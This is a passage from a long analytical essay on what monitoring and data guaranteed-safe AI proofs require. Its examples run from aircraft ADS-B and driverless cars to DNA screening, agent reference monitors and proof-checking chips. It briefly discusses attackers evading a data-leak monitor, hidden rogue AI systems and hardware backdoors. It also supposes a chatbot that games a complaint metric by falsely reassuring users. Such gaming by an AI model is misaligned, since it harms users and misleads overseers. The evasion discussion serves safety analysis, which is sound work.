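These standards are good enough to warn a pilot about traffic 10 kilometres away, but they are loose compared with the zone in the ACAS X proofs. An airliner flying at 250 m/s covers the zone's 150-metre radius in 0.6 seconds. Altitude is an even tighter constraint. The regulations require an aircraft's reported altitude to be within 125 feet of its altimeter reading 95% of the time, but the zone extends only 100 feet up and down. If two aircraft could each be off by 125 feet, their reported altitudes would have to differ by 350 feet to show that they were at least 100 feet apart. Equipment may well do better than this, but a proof can rely only on what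 the rules require. The theorems about exact positions therefore need a considerable margin before they apply to real aircraft.

### Tracking aircraft for other purposes

To avoid a collision, a pilot needs to know where the other aircraft is and where it is going, and the system has to connect each report with the next. Neither requires knowing who owns the aircraft. But each broadcast normally includes a unique address, and the FAA's *ADS-B Privacy* acknowledges that anyone with a receiver can use it to identify the aircraft and follow it in real time. It adds that aviation groups cited the lack of privacy as a reason owners were reluctant to install ADS-B Out. That reluctance also matters for safety, because the system can only warn pilots about aircraft that take part.

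The FAA offers several partial remedies. Owners can ask to have their aircraft put on a list, and tracking companies that use FAA data must then hide the aircraft's registration number from the public, according to NBAA's *Limiting Aircraft Data Displayed (LADD)*. But FLYING Magazine's *Thoughts on FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 and Data Privacy* points out that people who pick up the signals themselves don't have to honour the list.

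A second programme gives an aircraft a temporary address that the public can't look up. AIN's *FAA Updates ADS-B Privacy ICAO Address Program* (2024) reports that the interval for requesting a new one is 20 days. The aircraft's position remains visible, though, and FLYING Magazine notes that if one address disappears and another appears in the same place, both probably belong to the same aircraft. Owners can also ask the FAA to withhold their details from the public register, according to AOPA's *FAA enables aircraft registration privacy*.

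Anyone with a receiver can pick up a signal that every nearby aircraft can use. Jack Sweeney, who publishes the flights of Elon Musk's private jet, told followers that the account would stay up. Aviation Week's *Redacted* explains that Sweeney collects signals from more than 800 contributors around the world, and that this is much harder to prevent than access to a register.

Governments and airports also use the same data to collect taxes and fees, an example of function creep, in which data collected for one purpose later serves another. AIN's *Airports Using ADS-B Tracking To Assess Aircraft Fees Still Draws Ire* (2026) describes a dispute over airports that use the broadcasts to charge fees. Los Angeles County uses them to find aircraft that owe property tax, as Walsh reports in *California Pilots Challenge Use of ADS-B Data for Aircraft Taxes* (2026). A clause in the ALERT Act, a House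 bill, would restrict such billing without the owner's or operator's consent, according to Ryan's *Consumer Group Targets ADS-B Billing Restriction in ALERT Act* (2026). A legal restriction seems more promising than disguising the aircraft, because a tax office has to obey the law and can't easily hide its actions, though it would do little about hobbyists who use the data.

### The rules after the Washington collision

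On January 29, 2025, an American Airlines regional jet and a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that ADS-B In, which receives position broadcasts from other aircraft, could have made the pilots more aware of each other. US rules required many aircraft to send these broadcasts but didn't require any to receive them.

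The FAA's *Revision to Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B) Out Equipment and Use Requirements* (2019) also allowed some aircraft on sensitive government missions to fly without broadcasting. The military exploited this exception to fly near busy airports around Washington and elsewhere without broadcasting, according to *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026), a statement from the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats.

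On December 7, 2026, congressional leaders announced an agreement on the ROTOR Act, which would require every aircraft that must have ADS-B Out to have ADS-B In as well by the end of 2031 (Walsh, *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*, 2026). The military could no longer use an existing exception for routine flights, training to maintain pilots' skills or transporting other federal officials. The FAA would also have to plan the next steps for ACAS X, partly to improve protection at low altitude, where existing systems are limited. Larger aircraft would need built-in systems with audible and visual alerts, while some others could use portable receivers (Daleo, *Congress Strikes Deal on ADS-B Legislation*, 2026). Both chambers still have to pass the bill. Of the Safety Board's 50 recommendations after the accident, 47 remain open.

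The receiver requirement would improve safety without collecting new data, because it makes pilots use signals that other aircraft already send. The military provisions would extend the monitoring, and they took longer to agree on. *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026) reports that negotiators had settled the receiver requirement by mid-November but were still discussing military flights. A broadcast system covers only the aircraft that take part, so it does not show pilots any aircraft exempt from broadcasting.

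### How far does a driverless car have to see?

A driverless car doesn't need broadcasts because it needs to look only a short way ahead. Suppose it travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h), reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s². It covers 7.5 metres before the brakes come on and 18.75 metres while braking, so it stops in about 26 metres and 3 seconds. A person running at 5 m/s covers 15 metres in that time. So anyone more than about 41 metres away can't reach the car before it stops, even by running straight towards it.

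The delivery robot's safe-distance formula gives the same answer, as long as the car doesn't speed up while it reacts. The table's figures for other speeds and a wet road come from the same formula.

| Speed and braking | Distance to stop | Time to stop | Distance the car has to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s, dry road (6 m/s²) | 13 m | 2.2 s | 24 m |
| 15 m/s, dry road (6 m/s²) | 26 m | 3.0 s | 41 m |
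| 15 m/s, wet road (4 m/s²) | 36 m | 4.3 s | 57 m |
| 25 m/s, dry road (6 m/s²) | 65 m | 4.7 s | 88 m |

All these distances are within the range of the cameras and lidar (laser distance sensors) on current driverless cars. With a clear view, the car can therefore be guaranteed to be stationary in any collision with someone moving no faster than 5 m/s. This is the passive safety that Mitsch and colleagues proved for robots. It doesn't require a citywide sensor network, anyone's identity or a record of where people were a minute ago. So local sensing can sometimes support a guarantee in an open environment, if the guarantee covers only local events.

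But a car that stopped whenever somebody was within 41 metres would hardly ever move in a city. Most of those people are walking along the pavement and don't intend to step into the road. To drive at a useful speed, the car has to assume something about what they will do.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, proposed a set of such assumptions in 2017 under the name Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. It turns ordinary rules of careful driving into formulas. For one car following another, the minimum gap is

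vᵣρ + aρ²/2 + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

The rear car travels at vᵣ and the front car at v_f. The rear car takes time ρ to respond, may accelerate at up to a during that time, and then brakes at b or more. The front car might brake at up to B. If both travel at 15 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 6 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the gap is 15 metres.

The required gap depends heavily on B, the hardest braking assumed for the front car. If the front car can brake at 10 m/s², the gap has to be 17.8 metres, so a car following at 15 metres might hit it. If the front car could stop instantly, as in a crash with a lorry, the gap would have to be 29 metres. A manufacturer can choose B from brake tests and samples of ordinary traffic, without identifying any drivers. But a more cautious value requires a larger gap, which other drivers will keep moving into.

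Similar rules cover changing lanes, giving way and driving where the view is limited. The proof shows that if everyone follows the rules, nobody collides. If someone else breaks them, a car that follows them may still be in a collision, but by the scheme's definition it won't have caused the collision. This helps manufacturers and gives courts and regulators something precise to check. It is a much weaker guarantee for people on the street, who care more about whether they are hit than about who was responsible.

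### Where local sensing runs out

Operators also limit their cars to an operational design domain, the set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which an automated system is meant to work. California requires manufacturers to state these conditions and to prevent the car from driving itself outside them. These limits make the environment less open, but the car must then recognise when conditions are leaving the permitted range. Zou (2026) argues in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that the car must also work out what the change means for safety. Rain, for example, can reduce how far the car sees while increasing how far it needs to see.

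Longer sensor range doesn't help if something blocks the view. If a child could step out from behind a parked van 10 metres ahead, the car in the example can travel at no more than 8.4 m/s (30 km/h) and still stop in time. At 5 metres, the limit is 5.3 m/s (19 km/h). In January 2026, a car operated by Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. By Waymo's account, the child ran out from behind a double-parked vehicle, and the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. The child had minor injuries. With the reaction time and braking used above, a car needs 8.6 metres to stop from 17 mph, so the child probably came into view closer than that. Guaranteeing that the car could stop in time would have required a lower speed or a camera on the other side of the parked vehicle.

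People who break the rules can also come from beyond the car's view. A driver who runs a red light at 20 m/s covers 60 metres in the 3 seconds the car needs to stop. To be certain of avoiding that driver, the car would have to see 60 metres up the side street, and in most cities buildings block that view. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety lets the car assume that others will normally give way when they should. The car then doesn't need to see round the corner, but it is no longer guaranteed to avoid a driver who fails to give way.

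Many driverless cars also depend on information that they can't sense during a trip. Waymo maps streets in detail before it offers rides on them. To do this, it records whole neighbourhoods in advance and again when the roads change, although the map needs kerbs, lanes and signals, not faces or number plates. Waymo's cars can also request advice from remote staff in confusing situations.

On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put traffic lights out across much of the city. Many Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service. Waymo said its cars normally treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sometimes ask staff to confirm. The power cut produced so many requests at once that some cars waited a long time for an answer.

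The cars could handle one dark traffic signal, but not hundreds at once. Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 normally asks for help once an hour, and each request takes a staff member one minute. On average, about 17 staff are busy. If each car instead asks every five minutes, 200 are busy. No sensor on an individual car measures this total demand for help. Stopping is a reasonable fallback for one car, but much less so for a whole fleet. Ma and colleagues warn that repeated cautious waiting can avoid immediate conflicts and still end in deadlock, which is roughly what happened.

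Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts. This extends monitoring well beyond the street, but only to the electricity supply, so it reveals almost nothing about individuals.

### What the safety record shows

Waymo's published figures up to September 2025 cover 127 million miles without a human driver. Compared with estimated rates for human drivers in the same cities, Waymo reports about 90% fewer crashes for both those with serious injuries and those in which a pedestrian was hurt. Waymo made this comparison itself, and the result depends on how it adjusts the human figures, but modest errors in that adjustment could not explain such a large difference.

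The figures are weaker evidence about deaths. Roughly one person dies on American roads for every 80 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet would need about 240 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is lower. Averages also give little information about unusual days, because a blackout that stops cars all over a city still affects only a tiny share of 127 million miles.

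This record is good evidence that local sensing can make driving much safer than human driving. It isn't evidence for the theorems, because most broken assumptions don't lead to a crash. To test the assumptions, the operator would have to count separately how often other drivers brake harder than B or run red lights.

### Broadcasting or carrying the sensors

Aircraft broadcast their positions and cars don't, mainly because aircraft need to detect traffic from much farther away. An airliner may need to know about traffic 20 kilometres away, perhaps inside a cloud, while a car in town needs to sense only about 41 metres. Pilots are also easier to regulate than pedestrians. They already have licences, and their aircraft have registration numbers. Regulators can bar aircraft without transmitters from busy airspace, but a city couldn't bar pedestrians without transmitters from its streets.

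| | Aircraft with ADS-B and ACAS X | Driverless car |
|---|---|---|
| What the proofs establish | No near collision if the advice is in a proven safe region | No collision if everyone keeps to the rules, or no collision while moving if nobody exceeds a top speed |
| What others have to do | Broadcast, and manoeuvre only within limits | Keep to limits on speed, braking and right of way |
| Who gets the data | Anyone with a receiver | The car's operator |
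| Main gap | Aircraft that don't transmit | People the sensors can't see |

Each approach creates a different privacy problem. An ADS-B signal contains only a few facts about an aircraft, but it normally includes an identity and is broadcast to everyone. A car's cameras record far more, including people who never agreed to be recorded, but the footage goes to one company. That company can delete it within seconds or keep it for years, and may have to hand it to the police. The stopping-distance calculation uses only the last few seconds of footage, so storing it longer needs another justification, such as training, investigating crashes or checking the model.

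Cars could also broadcast their positions to each other, which would reveal a car approaching from behind a building but not a child behind a parked van. The broadcasts would create a public record of everyone's car journeys, much like the one aircraft owners are now trying to escape. A car can protect the child by slowing down, which delays passengers by a few seconds and requires no new data about anyone.

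## What must be watched when harm passes through biology, people or the internet?

A car hits somebody within metres and seconds of the decision that caused the collision, so its own sensors can cover most of what matters. A strand of DNA, a chatbot's answer or a request to a distant server can do harm months later and in another country, through people and machines the operator never observes. No sensor on the system itself can rule that out, so how much the operator must monitor depends largely on what it claims. The operator needs information about everyone an output might reach to support a claim about everything that follows from it, but may need very little to support a claim about the output alone.

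### The dispute about DNA synthesis

Laboratories order DNA by sending a sequence to a company, which makes the molecule and posts it. Some make their own with a benchtop machine. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes DNA synthesis as the natural place for a safeguard, because that is when a design on a computer becomes a physical molecule.

Proponents of guaranteed safe AI have suggested safeguards of very different breadth. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) imagine a world in which no DNA synthesis machine operates without a proof of safety. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI that can verify, for any sequence, that the risk of harmful applications is below a cautious limit. In the same paper, their list of easier tasks includes a narrower safeguard, DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

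Dickson, who also raised the objection about brain maps, objects to the broad version. Dickson argues that scientists would have to simulate a new virus and the whole human body for years to predict precisely what the virus would do to somebody. One of the most advanced simulations of 2022 covered a single, very simple cell for 20 minutes. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, so simulating one body for a year would be nearly a billion billion times as large a task, even if human cells were equally simple. A commenter replied that nobody had proposed making such predictions, because the plan was only to check narrower questions, such as whether a machine is making a specified pathogen.

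The paper makes both claims, so each of them is partly right about it. Dickson is also right that the broad claim is out of reach, although a guarantee wouldn't need an exact simulation if scientists had a suitable bound. Pedestrians' top speed gives the delivery robot such a bound, but nobody knows of a similar one for DNA, where a small change to a sequence can greatly change what it does.

In his reply to Dickson, Omohundro defends an even narrower proposal, in which a synthesis machine would make only sequences that a governing body had signed cryptographically, and would erase its keys if anybody tampered with it. The proof would then be about a machine that checks signatures, and would involve no biology. The governing body would have to assess the biology when deciding what to sign, and researchers with a new sequence would have to wait for its decision.

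| Claim about the machine | What somebody has to know | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| It makes only signed sequences | Whether the machine is intact and the keys are secure | The committee signs something harmful |
| It never makes a sequence on a list of hazards | The list, and the sequence in every order | A hazard isn't on the list |
| It never makes anything that works like a listed hazard | What every ordered sequence would do | A hazard works in a new way |
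| Nothing it makes will harm anybody | How any sequence could affect any person, and what customers will do with it | Nothing, if the claim is true |

### What screening can and cannot recognise

Many DNA companies already screen their orders. *CRC-Screen* (Hasan, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Software compares each sequence with lists of known pathogens and toxins, staff review any order it flags, and the company sometimes asks the customer for further assurances. Screening requires a well-kept list of hazards, the contents of every order and some information about the customer. The companies therefore monitor everyone who buys DNA from them, including the great majority who are doing ordinary research, but nobody else.

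According to *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024), members of an industry consortium voluntarily screen an estimated 80% of the world's DNA synthesis, but nobody can check whether a company's screening is up to date. The paper proposes a way to screen orders without disclosing their contents, and certificates that would let authorised laboratories order hazardous sequences.

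Most screening compares orders with a list of known hazards, so it works best when a dangerous order resembles something on the list. AI makes that resemblance less dependable. Hasan cites 2025 work by Wittmann and colleagues on AI-designed versions of proteins that can keep their function while differing enough to fall below the screening software's thresholds. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* makes the same point and stresses that the near-term concern includes new versions of known hazards as well as wholly new designs. A machine that provably never makes a listed sequence could therefore still make an unlisted one with the same function.

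Hasan tried to put a guaranteed limit on how often a screen misses hazards. The screen gives each order a score and flags it if the score is above a threshold. To set the threshold, Hasan tested the screen on n known toxins that it hadn't learned from, and chose the highest threshold at which

(number missed + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

If future hazards resemble those n toxins, the screen will miss at most a share α of them on average. With the 55 or so toxins available for this step, even a perfect score can't support a limit below about 1.8%. A limit of one in a thousand requires 999 toxins, which the public database Hasan used could supply.

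A simple similarity search failed completely on unfamiliar toxins. Hasan left out one biological family of toxins at a time, such as those of a group of snakes or spiders, and tested the screen on the missing family. Keeping misses below 5% required a threshold so low that the search also flagged every harmless protein. Its guarantee would be as empty as the parked robot's. Hasan deliberately used a cruder search than companies do, so the result exaggerates the weakness of real screening.

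A combined screen did much better, missing nothing in any of the ten families and wrongly flagging only one harmless protein. It added five language models' assessments of a description of each protein, and a measure of how closely that description resembled those of known toxins. But the guaranteed limit on its miss rate was still between 24% and 49%, because the theorem adds a penalty for how much the new family's scores differ from the old ones. Calculating that penalty requires examples of the new family, which are unavailable for a hazard nobody has seen.

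The test was also much easier than screening real orders, because the descriptions came from the same database entries that identified the proteins as toxins, and a customer with bad intentions won't supply an honest description. The test found all 29 toxins in the largest family, but a sample that small is compatible with a true miss rate of about 10%.

Screening can start earlier, while an AI is still designing the sequence. *PEN-STACK* (2026) describes tools for AI agents that design changes to genomes, including a screen that runs before any laboratory protocol leaves the system. In a check on eight designs, the screen passed four medical treatments, refused or flagged three known hazards and sent one other dangerous design for human review. The developers use these same eight designs to test the screen's rules, and they do not claim that it is certified. Even eight correct answers on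 unseen designs would have been consistent with an error rate of up to 31%.

### What would a claim about advice have to observe?

A chatbot's developer can make a claim about the chatbot's text or about its effects on people. Advice to take ibuprofen for back pain is fine for most adults but risky for somebody with a stomach ulcer. To prove that the advice does no harm, a verifier would need to know the reader's medical history and whether the reader will follow the advice. Dalrymple and colleagues include a medical adviser among their examples of guaranteed safe AI, and they list for it a world model of the human body and the environmental causes of disease.

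Misinformation can also harm people who have never used the chatbot. Dickson points out that a user might post an answer on social media, put it in a political speech or email it to anyone in the world, so the developer can't tell whose minds to model. Even an accurate answer can become misinformation if, for example, a user posts a chatbot's description of a 2019 flood as today's news.

To test a claim about outcomes, the developer would have to find out who saw an answer, what they already believed, whom they told and what they then did. It would also need to know what would have happened without the answer, which requires a comparison group. Suppose that 1% of people with back pain go to hospital within a month anyway, and a chatbot's advice raises this to 1.01%. For an 80% chance of detecting the increase by the usual statistical standard, the developer would have to compare about 15.5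 million users with as many similar people who hadn't asked the chatbot. It would need hospital records for all 31 million. Misinformation has no equivalent of a hospital record, so the developer would have to monitor what people read and believe.

Among other ways around this, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a developer could promise only that the chatbot never gives advice it "believes" to be harmful. Checking that promise wouldn't require anyone to monitor users, but it would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network, which they acknowledge is difficult. Like Bengio's predictor, an AI with honest but mistaken beliefs could keep the promise and still do harm.

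Another option is to measure something simpler that usually goes along with harm, such as complaints. Such measures tend to stop working once a system optimises for them, a problem known as Goodhart's law. A chatbot trained to keep complaints down might learn to reassure people who ought to see a doctor. People also disagree about what counts as harm, and more data will not settle that disagreement.

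Claims about the text itself are far easier to check. For example, a developer might promise that the chatbot never recommends more than the official maximum dose of a medicine. Checking this requires the official guidance and the chatbot's answer, but no information about the reader. It also requires software that can recognise a dose however the chatbot words it, and that software will make mistakes. The promise also doesn't protect the person with the ulcer, for whom the normal dose may be too much.

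Checking a narrower claim isn't always less intrusive. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that armies of persuasive bots shouldn't be able to manipulate media without "proof of humanness". This replaces the very hard question of whether a message will mislead people with the much simpler one of whether a human posted it. But a website can only answer that by checking everyone who posts, and the check wouldn't stop a human from posting a chatbot's misleading text.

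### Ordinary requests and a distant database

Software is hard to verify, even though it looks like the easiest of these cases because anyone with a program's code can in principle work out exactly what it will do. A commenter on Dickson's article explained the difficulty. Engineers can prove that a program never writes outside its own memory or never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. But a program might also send a series of innocent requests that trigger an unknown bug in an old version of MySQL, a widely used database, on a server somewhere on the internet. To prove that this can't happen, the verifier would need the code of every system the program might contact.

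Knowing the code on other people's servers might not be enough, since some bugs appear only with particular settings or records. The verifier would then need an inventory of those servers, including what is stored on them, and would have to update it whenever somebody installed a patch. Few owners would agree to that, and the inventory would be very useful to criminals. An operator could avoid the problem by forbidding the AI agent to affect anything outside itself, but an agent that can't send requests has few uses.

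It is more practical to prove that the database is safe than to prove that the agents using it are. If its owner can prove that no series of requests will crash it, the owner doesn't need to monitor the agents sending those requests or know anything about them. Omohundro took much the same position in the discussion, describing the goal as infrastructure that is safe against attacks by AI. The drawback is that every database owner has to do this work, including those who haven't updated their databases for fifteen years.

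### Proving that an agent obeys a policy

The agent's operator can prove the more modest claim that the agent obeys a written policy, such as "never send confidential data outside the company". A reference monitor, a program that every action must pass through, enforces the policy. Before the agent runs a command or sends a file, the monitor works out what result the action would have and blocks it if the policy forbids it. The monitor needs the agent's own files, messages and actions, but no information about the rest of the internet.

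Terms like "confidential" are hard to monitor because a detector can usually give only a probability that a document is confidential. The simplest monitors round this to yes or no. If one message has a 45% chance of being confidential and another has a 25% chance, a monitor with a 50% cut-off treats both as harmless, although the chance that at least one is confidential could be as high as 70%.

In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) keep the probabilities and calculate the highest risk consistent with them. In their example, an employee asks an agent to remove the confidential parts of one file, combine the result with another file and send it to a supplier. The first file has a 90% chance of being confidential and the second a 20% chance, and the redaction tool fails 10% of the time.

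| | If all errors are independent | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| The first file is still confidential after redaction | 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% | 10% |
| The combined file is confidential | 9% + 20% − 1.8% = 27.2% | 10% + 20% = 30% |

In the worst case, the tool fails only when the first file is confidential, and the second file is confidential only when the first has been cleaned successfully. If the company blocks anything with a risk of 30% or more, a monitor that assumes independence sends the file and the cautious one doesn't. The difference can be much larger when an agent runs the same redaction tool twice. If the tool overlooks a name the first time, it will probably overlook it again, so the second run probably won't cut the risk of failure from 10% to 1%, as it would if the two runs were independent.

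The exact worst case takes too long to calculate for complicated tasks, because the number of combinations doubles with every additional fact. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore track only the probability of each fact and each pair of facts. They prove that this shortcut never underestimates the exact worst case. The calculation took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average for the agent tasks they tried.

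The resulting guarantee is precise. The probability that an action breaks the policy is no higher than the calculated figure, however the detectors' errors are correlated, provided that:

- each detector and tool fails with a probability inside its stated limits;
- the rules correctly describe what each command does with data;
- an attacker can't get round the monitor, change the policy or make the tools fail more often.

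The limits on the failure rate come from testing. By the rule of three, 1,000 representative documents without a mistake support a limit of about 0.3%. The assumption about attackers is much harder to justify, because someone who can word a secret so that the detector misses it can make the failure rate whatever they like. The paper leaves it to others to determine whether real tools can resist this.

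In tests on recorded agent tasks, the method blocked every action whose exact worst-case risk was above the limit, as the theorem guarantees. At least 98% of the actions it blocked were over the limit. A method that assumed independence let through up to 40% of the actions that should have been blocked. The tests used random numbers as error probabilities, so they show that the calculation works but not how many leaks it would prevent in a real office.

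Small risks add up over long tasks. If an agent combines 100 files, each with a 1% chance of being confidential, the chance that at least one is confidential is 63% if the files are independent and 100% in the worst case. The monitor then has to block the agent or ask the user for permission, and people who get too many such requests stop reading them. Agents also write their own scripts, and nobody can describe in advance what those scripts will do with data.

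Even a perfect monitor of this kind would let the agent crash the distant database. The requests are innocent, so the policy allows them.

### Why ARIA turned to cybersecurity

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has changed what it tries to guarantee. In 2024 it set out to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and it focused on software that controls physical systems. This was meant to persuade the world to deploy powerful AI only behind verified gatekeepers.

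In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained its change of direction. The programme had been about to choose a team to develop specialised AI for its tools, but Dalrymple cancelled the selection because general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have most of the necessary abilities. The money would instead go into the tools themselves, which would now also cover software, computer hardware and teams of AI agents. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power stations, water systems and air traffic control that used to run on their own wires but now use the internet.

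In May 2026 Nora Ammann, by then the director, issued a second version of Dalrymple's thesis, which makes cybersecurity the initial focus. It puts the amount moved into tools at £18 million. The two documents give several reasons for the change:

- AI is getting better at cyberattacks, so the need for secure software is urgent.
- AI may change society sooner than expected, and projects in information technology produce results faster than projects in other fields.
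- An earlier American programme, HACMS, had shown that the approach works. Its verified software withstood determined attacks on real machines, including a helicopter with people on board, but the proofs took too much work to extend to larger systems. AI could now do much of that work.
- International agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time, so the programme would try to make society more resilient instead.

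Critics have long said that guaranteed safe AI suits closed, well-understood domains. One, apparently Hatfield-Dodds, complained that its advocates talk about such domains when asked whether it is feasible, and about powerful AI in general when asked why it matters. The change at ARIA gives this view some support, because the programme now starts with software, where the system being verified is itself made of logic. It treats continuous physical processes, unpredictable surroundings and imprecise probabilities as later and harder steps. For scientific models of epidemics, the climate or the economy, the second thesis suggests that verifiers may have to check whether a model is consistent instead of whether it is correct, and a consistent model of an epidemic can still be wrong about the disease.

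But ARIA presents the change as a broadening of the programme, and none of its stated reasons is that a world model failed in an open environment. The list of later applications still includes energy, transport, medical devices and robots that work among people. Programmes also have good reasons to begin with whatever is easiest to demonstrate, particularly when they end in 2027.

A safety proof needs a narrow point of contact with the world, whose possible inputs engineers can describe completely. A firewall has one, even though the internet is about as open as an environment can be, with billions of users, many of them hostile. Everything that reaches the firewall arrives as a string of bits, and a proof can cover every possible string without any information about who sent it. This suggests that critics are slightly wrong to treat openness itself as the obstacle. A pavement has no narrow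 point of contact that engineers could describe this way. A chatbot's input is also a string, but its effects on readers don't pass through such a point.

### The harm that a narrow claim leaves out

A verified firewall can stop intruders, but it will still correctly deliver a dangerous command from an authorised engineer who has been tricked into sending it. How much this matters depends on how much of the total risk lies outside the verified claim. Dickson gives a rough example from missions to Mars, about half of which have failed. One analysis attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. If so, perfect software would have reduced the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

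That calculation works for accidents but can fail for deliberate attacks, because attackers look for gaps in a guarantee. Screening 80% of the world's DNA synthesis could catch about 80% of the hazardous orders that customers place by mistake, but it may stop far fewer than 80% of deliberate attacks, since an attacker can look for a supplier that doesn't screen. A narrow guarantee is most useful against attackers when the routes it leaves open are difficult or expensive.

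Tegmark and Omohundro would close the remaining routes by putting a check at every stage. In their example, terrorists use AI to design a virus, have a laboratory make it, and then release it from drones. The design software, the chips it runs on, the factories that make the chips, the DNA synthesisers and the drones would each require a proof before operating. An attack would have to get past all the checks, so each could be fairly narrow. But a check on synthesisers works only if every synthesiser has it, so somebody would have to make sure that nobody anywhere was using one without it.

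## Would guarding against unverified AI require watching everyone?

The manufacturer of the delivery robot can prove that its own robots are safe, but that proof doesn't protect anyone from a rival's unverified robot. The evidence for the manufacturer's claim comes from the robot and the streets around it. Showing that nobody anywhere is running a dangerous AI would require ruling one out in every building that could house it. If a single system could cause a catastrophe, checking 99% of those buildings wouldn't be enough.

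People who run the two claims together can easily conclude that verified AI requires mass surveillance. That conclusion depends on four premises:

- An unverified AI could do catastrophic harm, however well other systems are verified.
- Somebody would run one if they could.
- They could do so with equipment that is easy to get and easy to hide.
- Nobody could find out in time without watching people.

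The premise about equipment matters most, because it largely decides whether inspectors can look for machines instead.

### Hardware that runs only proven code

Tegmark and Omohundro want chips themselves to block unsafe software. Their plan uses proof-carrying code, software that comes with a formal proof that it meets a specification. Before running a program, the chip would check its proof and reject the program if the proof was missing or invalid. Checking a proof is easy, even when finding it is extremely hard. One program that checks mathematical proofs is only 300 lines long.

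A global standard would require all makers of sufficiently powerful hardware to build in this check. They could also add other controls, such as making chips stop working outside a permitted area or need a steady supply of digital tokens. A regulator could then withhold the tokens to shut down the AI systems that depend on them.

The plan puts these controls in hardware because laws and company policies can't control copies of a model. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that when Meta gave academics access to a powerful language model, somebody leaked it within a week. If every powerful chip checked proofs, nobody would need to watch the chips' users. But the plan has to cover nearly all powerful chips, including those already sold, because a dangerous program could run on any large enough set of chips that don't check proofs.

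They also argue that safety requires proof, citing Gödel's completeness theorem. The theorem says that any statement true in every situation allowed by a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. So if a safety property has no proof, some allowed situation violates it, and a powerful AI may well find that situation. But the axioms may allow situations that are impossible in reality. If the delivery robot's model sets no limit on how fast pedestrians move, it allows one running at 100 m/s, so nobody can prove that the moving robot is safe, even though no real pedestrian runs that fast. A missing proof can therefore mean that the model is too loose, rather than that the system is dangerous.

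In the online discussion of Dickson's article, Omohundro went further, writing that his designs for a peaceful and abundant future require all AIs to operate under a single proven infrastructure, and that the period before then is the riskiest. When another commenter suggested that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure underground or off the planet, Omohundro agreed that hidden systems were potentially a huge problem. He proposed networks of sensors that provably transmit nothing unless they detect a specified situation, though he admitted that he didn't yet understand the dynamics very well. Such sensors would limit what anyone learns, but they would still be needed wherever a rogue system might be.

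### Is this the machine in the proof?

Even a declared chip has to match the verified design. Dickson asks how the buyer of a provably safe DNA synthesis machine could know that it matches the design in the proof. Its wiring might differ because of a manufacturing defect or a secret backdoor. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves cite an attack in which somebody hides an extra component in a chip. A rare instruction gradually charges the component, which eventually lets the attacker in.

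Remote services are even harder to check, because a chatbot's user sees only text and can't tell what produced it. Dickson concludes that any guarantee about a deployed system requires intensive, continuous physical inspection, with access to the hardware, source code and designs. AI companies would probably refuse this access, which would also create security risks.

Ammann replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that cryptography can tie a proof to a particular system. For example, a chip could hold a secret key and use it to sign a statement of which program it is running, and anyone could check the signature. Ammann accepts that this works only if nobody has tampered with the hardware. One proposed safeguard is a secure processor attached to each AI chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements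 About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips.

A signature proves only that the signer had the key, so a thief who extracts the key can make another machine impersonate the verified one. Someone also has to verify that the chip was made correctly in the first place. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists a closely related task, checking whether a scan of a chip's layout matches its design, among the unsolved problems.

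Dickson is therefore right that the proof needs physical evidence to go with it, but "continuous" may be too strong. With reliable seals, inspectors could check a machine at the factory and recheck it occasionally, as an electricity company does with a sealed meter. Until such seals exist, inspectors would have to stay on site. In both cases they would mostly watch machines and the people who work with them, and only at places they knew about.

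### Bostrom's vulnerable world

The best-known argument for watching everyone is about dangerous technology in general, not just AI. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that physicists had discovered how to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. If bombs had needed only household materials, no government could have collected all of those materials in time, and many cities would have been destroyed.

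According to the hypothesis, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- The world has no reliable way to solve its most serious problems of coordination between states.
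- People and states have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

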